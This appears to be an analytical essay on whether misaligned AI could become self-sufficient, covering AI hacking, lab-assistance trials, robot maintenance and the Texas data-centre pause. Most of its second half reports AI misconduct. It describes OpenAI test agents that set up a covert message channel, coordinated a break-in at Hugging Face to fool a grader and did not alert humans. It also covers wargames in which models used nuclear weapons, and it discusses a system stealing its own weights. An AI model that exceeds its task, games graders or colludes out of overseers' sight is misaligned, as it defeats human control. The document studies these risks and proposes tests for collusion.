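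In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results from a simulated network don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. A misaligned system that only needed computers to run on could choose badly defended ones, but it would have no such choice if it had to disable a particular country's armed forces.

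Results on real products are more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in a test on real software and hardware, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the most difficult category.

### Breaking a machine and running it

An intruder in a power station's computers can use whatever those computers control. The intruder may be able to stop a turbine, but can't replace a worn bearing unless the station has a machine that can do it. Hacking therefore helps an AI system much more with cutting off people's electricity, or threatening to, than with producing its own.

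Hacking could free a system from its developer, though. Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download and run a copy. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best of these models were four to seven months behind the leading private ones. Once copies are in circulation, the developer can't withdraw them or restore safeguards that someone has removed. If a misaligned system stole its own weights and spread them, the copies would be similarly hard to recall. But every copy would still depend on people's computers, buildings and electricity.

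### Hands in a laboratory

Yudkowsky's nanotechnology story starts with a person doing a little laboratory work for an AI system. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI helps people with almost no laboratory experience in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates, access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but not AI. The rest could also use the leading language models of the time, with safety filters off.

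The participants had to learn several skills involved in making a type of virus that laboratories commonly use to carry genes. The main measure was how many completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The trial had so few successes that its results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had designed the trial expecting about 19% to succeed without AI and 40% with it. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), who had expected 12% without AI and 27% with it.

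AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the group with AI, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group was ahead on 21. They also pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

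The same models did far better on written problems. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study of biology problems done on a computer, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. In the laboratory, models often gave participants the wrong DNA sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a technique is easier to copy from a video than from text. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, so the models could not see those participants' mistakes.

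Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The models date from mid-2025 and are now well behind the best. A repeat with current models would also have to be larger, with about 140 people in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 15%.

The trial also can't show how much AI helps experts. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that help for experts matters more and comes first. This criticism applies especially to Yudkowsky's story, because a misaligned system could hire a trained technician who already knows how to keep cells alive and would need only instructions and a plausible reason for the work. The system would also try to direct its helper, whereas novices in the trial had to ask the models the right questions.

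In other ways the trial was easier than a real plot would be. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, which a system working in secret would have to get from people who might ask what they were for.

### Who found the enzymes

AI may contribute more when professionals help it and the work begins on a computer. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) reported that Claude models had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes.

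Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for interesting enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that 950 AI agents searched for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most promising. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme.

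The search took about 20,000 agent-hours, roughly what one person would work in ten years. But Anthropic estimated that an experienced scientist would need only weeks or months for this kind of analysis, so an agent got much less done per hour than a scientist would. The agents' advantage was that 950 could work at once.

Experiments don't speed up in the same way. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes Anthropic saying "all of the lab work is performed by human scientists". Nobody yet knows what the enzymes do, and no journal has published a peer-reviewed account of them. Outside experts told Scripps News that the results were interesting but preliminary.

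Days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who had recently finished his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The Irish Times reported in *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that he had also been sharing the research with Claude. The Insider's Russian-language *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* adds that he had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and worried that Anthropic had used them for training. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that its biologists couldn't see users' conversations, and that it hadn't trained Claude on them.

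Mestre's unpublished work doesn't contradict the first of these replies. He also said that his group had analysed the same data from a 2022 experiment that Anthropic said its AI had found by itself. Two groups could independently find the same enzymes in the same data, so the match alone doesn't prove that Claude copied him.

Whoever deserves the credit, people ran the 2022 experiment and will have to find out what the enzymes do. The Insider reports that Anthropic's laboratory is also studying whether AI can run laboratory robots with little human involvement. If it can, an AI system could test its own ideas but would still need people to supply and repair the robots.

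### Machines that maintain machines

Cotra guessed that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. A robot that ran for 8,000 hours a year at half a person's speed would do the work of two people who each work 2,000 hours, so replacing 20 million people would take 10 million robots. This assumes that robots could do every task, which is what Lee doubts most.

The robots must also last long enough to build their replacements. Suppose building one takes 3,000 hours of human-speed work, including its share of the mining, parts and electricity. If it lasts two years, it does 8,000 hours of work, leaving 5,000 for everything else. If its motors fail after six months, it does only 2,000 hours, too few to build its replacement. The robot population would then shrink, however intelligent the system directing it. Lee's point about worn-out elbows therefore matters as much as progress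 in robots' software.

Losing some human workers would affect AI systems sooner than losing others. If the people who balance an electricity grid stopped work, a data centre might lose power within hours and have to rely on its generators until the fuel ran out. The loss of repair staff would take longer to matter. If 5% of a data centre's chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, about 60% would still be running after ten years, provided the cooling and power supply survived. Closing the chip factories would not immediately harm a system that already had its chips, but it would stop the system from growing, and any rival with a stockpile of chips could overtake it.

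### The Texas pause

In August 2026 Texas used its control over the electricity grid to put pressure on companies building data centres. Governor Greg Abbott ordered regulators to stop connecting new data centres until they had audited every proposed connection, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, postponed its study of how much power the first group of projects could draw.

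Casper (2026) reports in *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* that companies had asked to connect more than 1,800 projects to the grid, totalling over 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centres. The most electricity Texas had ever used at once was 91 gigawatts. Many projects may never be built, so the total probably overstates how much the companies depended on Texas.

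Jacobs reports in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* that regulators asked 377 data centre firms about their water and power use, and only 28 replied. Abbott then made answering a condition of connecting to the grid. In Emerson's terms, he was using the firms' dependence on the state to get information they had withheld when refusing had no consequences.

The audit also asked who owned and controlled each project. Human allies setting up Karnofsky's AI headquarters would have to answer truthfully or lie, and a lie would protect the headquarters only if nobody checked.

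The pause also didn't cover parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid, such as El Paso, or data centres that generated all their own power. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reports that about 300 large data centres could face delays. IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections* points out that companies could avoid the pause by installing gas turbines on site.

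A data centre with its own turbines still needs gas, spare parts and mechanics, so people could stop it. But they would have to act against each site separately, whereas Abbott held up hundreds of projects with one letter. Moving to another state would help a company only until that state did the same, and New York had already begun a year-long halt in July.

Abbott's stated concerns were electricity, water and Texans' quality of life, and he wanted the industry's jobs and investment to continue. The order, which left existing data centres running, is good evidence that a government can quickly slow the growth of AI, but much weaker evidence that one would cut off systems already in use, especially if hospitals and banks depended on them.

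### Signs that the dependence had ended

Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency is hard to test, since nobody can remove every human. Researchers could test parts of the supply chain instead. A company could lock the staff out of a working data centre for a year, leaving AI systems and robots to replace failed chips, fix leaks and deal with fires. The company would need to count every hour of human help, including advice by telephone and repairs by outside contractors. Otherwise the data centre might seem to run itself when people at other firms were doing the work.

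The same test would be harder in a chip factory, particularly if the robots also had to replace the machines that make the chips. Researchers could test laboratory work by giving an AI system an unfamiliar experiment, a budget and a room of robots, and seeing whether it could get a result that another laboratory could repeat. The most useful figure for robots in general would be how many hours a robot works before it wears out, compared with the hours of work needed to build and supply it.

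A high average level of automation wouldn't be enough for AI systems to do without people. Suppose keeping the systems running involves 1,000 kinds of task, all of them essential, and robots can do 990. People still do the other ten, and by refusing to do any one of them they could eventually stop the rest. But if only a few thousand people had the necessary skills, a system might pay or threaten all of them. A few thousand specialists could organise a strike more easily than 20 million workers could, but they would also be much easier to find, which would make their strike easier to break.

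## Evidence on whether AI systems fight, bargain or combine

AI systems that no longer needed people would still have to deal with one another. They might compete for chips and electricity, agree on how to share them, or combine against people. Researchers have mostly studied this by setting AI models against each other in games and simulated wars. But in July 2026 a large group of AI agents met by accident, and investigators could read their messages and private reasoning.

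### Agents that found each other

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It started tens of thousands of agents, each with its own problem, and meant to keep them apart. It had turned off its usual safeguards against hacking to see what the models could do at their best. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

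Many of the problems had no solution of the kind the test required. On 8 July an agent working on one of these problems found that it could leave notes for other agents in a system they all used to fetch software. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were writing to one another. By the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

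One agent with a large allowance of computing time became an organiser and divided the work among hundreds of others, which often passed parts of it on. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received tasks from it, directly or through others. It got this cooperation mostly by asking, though the agents may have treated its requests as orders, since OpenAI had trained them to work with other agents in some settings.

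Some agents gave up their own chance of success to help. Several experiments could work only if an agent risked failing its own task, so recruiters looked for agents with little computing time left and pressed them to volunteer. One agreed, then tried to delay for two hours, and gave in when another told it that the result would save hundreds. But like several other volunteers, it already believed it had spoiled its own attempt. The agent that first proposed one of these experiments removed its own version before finishing because it thought the risk to its score was too high.

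Cooperation also broke down at times. Agents overwrote each other's work, and one gave the rest about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan before going ahead. After one agent accidentally posed as another, some began signing their messages with a code that others could check. Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to make deals by checking each other's intentions, which is much harder, because a signature proves who sent a message but not that the sender will keep its word.

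### Asking, breaking in and keeping quiet

On 10 July, before the agents used force, some of them requested access to private data on Hugging Face, and a few got it. Early the next morning one agent found a way to break in, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join the attack. More than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the message board took part.

One agent noticed that it could send email and considered politely asking a researcher for his data, but first raised the idea with the other agents. One of them, apparently the agent behind the original break-in, objected that this would be manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped the plan. This is only one exchange, but it suggests that an agent can have qualms about influencing people without having any about taking over their computers.

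Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and at least one refused to take part for ethical reasons. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting a person. They found between three and six, and none of these agents alerted a person.

If each of 1,200 agents had independently had even a 0.25% chance of reporting the others, there would have been about a 95% chance of at least one report. This weakens the hope that a large conspiracy of AI systems will always contain an informer. But the agents weren't independent, because nearly all ran the same model. They also had no obvious way to reach a person, and nobody offered them a reward for reporting. Drexler's proposal relies on varied systems that people keep apart and question separately, and OpenAI's test had none of these features once the agents found the message board.

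People had a chance to notice too. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff had traced suspicious activity to an earlier message board on 27 June, but advised there was no need to stop the test. The company's incident response leaders didn't understand how much the agents were communicating.

### What the agents wanted

The two reports differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Fortune (2026) had given a similar account in July, quoting Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues concluded that most agents cared more about how OpenAI would mark the test than about finding solutions. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed that an automated marker would read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained the wrong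 way. They hoped Hugging Face's data would help them fool the marker.

They were wrong about the marker. OpenAI's marking didn't include this check, so they could have passed by handing in the answers they worked out on the first night.

Wijk and colleagues had AI systems classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
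|---|---|
| Learning about the marker or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared computers or passwords | 66 |
| Helping other agents or returning a favour | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications closely, and they think the first two reasons often overlapped. Agents acting for either of those reasons wanted to pass a test and weren't trying to gain control of people. The third reason is the most relevant to instrumental convergence, because two thirds of the agents wanted access that might be useful later for some unspecified purpose. But they were taking a hacking test, so they were already thinking about ways into computers.

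Training probably contributed to the incident. OpenAI says it had trained the main model for persistence and for working with other agents. In rare cases during training, agents had used improvised channels to communicate, and the training had reinforced this. The company calls the incident an "outlier scenario", in which impossible tasks, very long working times and messages from other agents happened to coincide. In a later experiment, the model's tendency to break into systems fell more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI gives its customers. That is a good reason not to expect a large group of customer-service agents to attack a company soon. It is less reassuring about models that companies run internally, which were the kind involved in the incident.

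The independent investigation lasted only six days and took place on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published account, and the investigators couldn't question the main model. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of the transcripts. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed.

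### Copies and rivals

About 95% of the attackers were copies of an unreleased OpenAI model and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models worked together readily, but both came from the same company and had similar training. Neither had anything to lose by helping the other, because any number of agents could pass the test. Rival systems competing for chips would be in a very different position, because one could succeed only by leaving less for the others.

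The incident is therefore good evidence that AI agents can combine on a large scale without anyone telling them to, but weak evidence that they would do so when their goals conflict. We can't tell whether these agents cooperated because they were copies, because they had learned to in training, or because they gave up almost nothing by sharing.

Rival systems might also benefit from each other without an alliance. On 19 July, agents running a third OpenAI model found access codes that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to take control of one of the company's internal systems again. They didn't need to share a goal with the earlier agents to do this.

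Copies of the same model have fought each other in experiments. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three AI models play the leaders of two imaginary nuclear powers, and each model played one game against itself. Claude Sonnet 4 used nuclear weapons against its copy by the fourth turn, and the game was over by the seventh. Gemini 3 Flash crossed the nuclear threshold against its copy in the first turn. GPT-5.2 and its copy played all 40 turns without using nuclear weapons. The three pairs played different scenarios, so the models may not account for all of the difference. Still, being a copy of one's opponent evidently isn't enough to prevent fighting when the rules make the two sides enemies.

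### Alliances in games

The board game Diplomacy resembles a world of several rival AI systems more closely than OpenAI's test did. Players negotiate in private, then reveal their moves simultaneously, and their promises aren't binding. They usually need allies to get ahead and have to betray them to win outright. Payne describes a 2022 system by Anton Bakhtin and colleagues as an impressive negotiator with a troubling tendency to deceive. Earlier systems had achieved superhuman play in a version of the game without negotiation.

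An AI that plays Diplomacy well can therefore both combine with rivals and betray them. This is evidence of ability more than inclination, because deception is a normal part of the game and a player who deceives there may be honest elsewhere.

Payne also describes a study he did with Baptiste Alloui-Cros, in which language models made nearly 32,000 choices in repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, the game that Salib and Goldstein use to model conflict between people and AI. Google's models exploited opponents who cooperated and retaliated against those who didn't. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this ruined them, while Anthropic's adjusted to their opponents. So whether AI systems fight or combine may depend on which companies built them, and a forecast that treats them all alike could be badly wrong.

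### Simulated wars

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate in simple simulated military conflicts. The same year Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers described the situation. Both studies used models that are now far out of date.

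Payne's study was longer and more elaborate, with 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn both sides announced what they intended to do, then chose what they would actually do from 30 options, which ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Neither saw the other's choice until both had moved. To imitate accidents, the game sometimes replaced a choice with a more extreme one, and the opponent wasn't told.

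At least one side used nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%). The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself. In 76% of the games, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear strike (one on the enemy's homeland). Three games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it deliberately in one, and in the other two the accident rule turned a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2 into a full launch.

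| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used nuclear weapons | Games in which it threatened or launched a strategic strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% |

The wins leave out games between copies.

Models did what they had announced about 70% of the time. When the stakes were low, 84% of Claude's moves matched what it had announced, but its more aggressive moves usually went further than announced. Its opponents could see this pattern in the record but failed to adjust.

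The other side backed down only 25% of the time after a nuclear threat or attack, and only 18% of the time once a side had actually used the weapons. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline despite having more nuclear weapons than its opponents, because they had learned that it wouldn't use them. This fits the evidence from disputes between states that superior weapons don't reliably make the other side obey.

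The list of options included eight concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model picked any of them in more than 600 choices. The mildest option any model chose was to return to the starting positions, which accounted for 6.9% of choices.

### Why nobody settled

The rules of Payne's game gave the AI models little reason to make a deal, so its results are weak evidence that models prefer force to deals. In Fearon's model, the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war is only as wide as the losses they would suffer by fighting. In Payne's game, fighting wore down both sides' forces, but territory decided the winner, and the side that chose the more extreme action generally gained territory. If the final score ignores losses from fighting, that range shrinks to nothing.

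A game ended when one side gained enough territory, one side surrendered, both launched everything at once, or the turns ran out. No game could end in a negotiated peace. Payne acknowledges that territory stood for any contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss. His results are therefore evidence about how models behave in a constant-sum game, and they don't show how often models would settle if they could gain by it. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), a later set of tests, may be more useful here because its scenarios include arms control as well as escalation.

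The models were also playing parts. In his instructions, Payne described one leader as unpredictable and keen on risk, and in one scenario he told the aggressor that the opportunity might not come again. He replies that the three models behaved very differently with the same instructions, so the instructions alone can't explain what they did. He is right, but Summerfield and colleagues' comparison of a model to an actor still applies.

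Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained American and Soviet leaders in the Cuban missile crisis. The models also had nothing to lose, because the wars were simulated. A misaligned system that started a real nuclear war might lose the computers it runs on, so we might expect such a system to be more careful than Payne's models.

In Payne's games without a time limit, GPT-5.2 showed restraint and lost. When the instructions set a final turn, it became willing to use nuclear weapons in every game and won most of them. A real system that expected its makers to replace it next month could also become more willing to take risks, since it would have less to lose. But Payne's scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways from those without, and he admits that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of those differences.

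### Telling rivalry from collusion

Researchers could repeat the OpenAI accident deliberately, on computers with no outside connection. They could put agents in groups of ten, give them some impossible problems, and let them leave messages for each other. To help explain any cooperation, they could make some groups from copies of one model and others from competing companies' models. They could also vary whether all ten agents in a group could pass or only three.

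| | Everyone can pass | Only three can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | Closest to what happened at OpenAI | Sharing answers would suggest loyalty to copies, or a habit of helping |
| Models from competing companies | Sharing answers would suggest that agents combine when it costs them little | Sharing answers would suggest a habit of helping any AI system |

The bottom right cell matters most to people who hope that rival AI systems will keep each other in check. If agents cooperated there as freely as they did at OpenAI, using one company's system to monitor another's would be much less safe. The researchers could then give every agent an easy way to report cheating, and offer some of them a full score for doing so. Silence from an agent that would have gained by reporting would be much stronger evidence of collusion than silence from an agent that had nobody to tell.

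Researchers can use prices to test whether AI systems collude, even if the systems never exchange a message. Suppose two AI systems run competing shops, each item costs a shop £5, and ordinary competition would bring the price down to about £6. If both charge £9, they may be colluding, or they may just be bad at setting prices. Researchers could force one shop to charge £7 for a week and watch the other. If the other shop cut its price to £6 for a while and then went back to £9, it would seem to be punishing a breach of an unspoken agreement. If it kept its price at £9 and lost its customers, it would probably just be bad at setting prices. If it cut its price and never raised it again, the two shops would be competing.

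A similar comparison could show whether models protect each other from being shut down. Researchers could tell a model that a failing AI system will be switched off if it gets a bad report, then ask the model to assess it. They could do the same with an ordinary computer program and with a human worker who would lose his job. If the model were too generous only to other AI systems, it would be favoring them, but if it were equally generous to the worker, it might just be avoiding harm.

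To find out whether models prefer deals to force, researchers could change Payne's game so that each side's score was whatever it had left after subtracting its losses from the war. In half the games, a referee would enforce any agreement the two sides made. If models settled with a referee but fought without one, they would be fighting because they couldn't trust each other, as Fearon's states do. If they fought even with a referee, they would either be bad at bargaining or prefer fighting. The prize could be computing time for a model's next task, which would make the stakes a little more real, although the model might not care about that task.

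A model may behave better when it recognises one of these tests. The agents at OpenAI knew they were in a test, but they rarely seemed to think about people reading their messages, and most of their deception was meant to fool an automated grader that didn't exist. Companies now run thousands of agents at once for ordinary work, so they could also search the records of that work for agents that have found each other without anyone arranging it.
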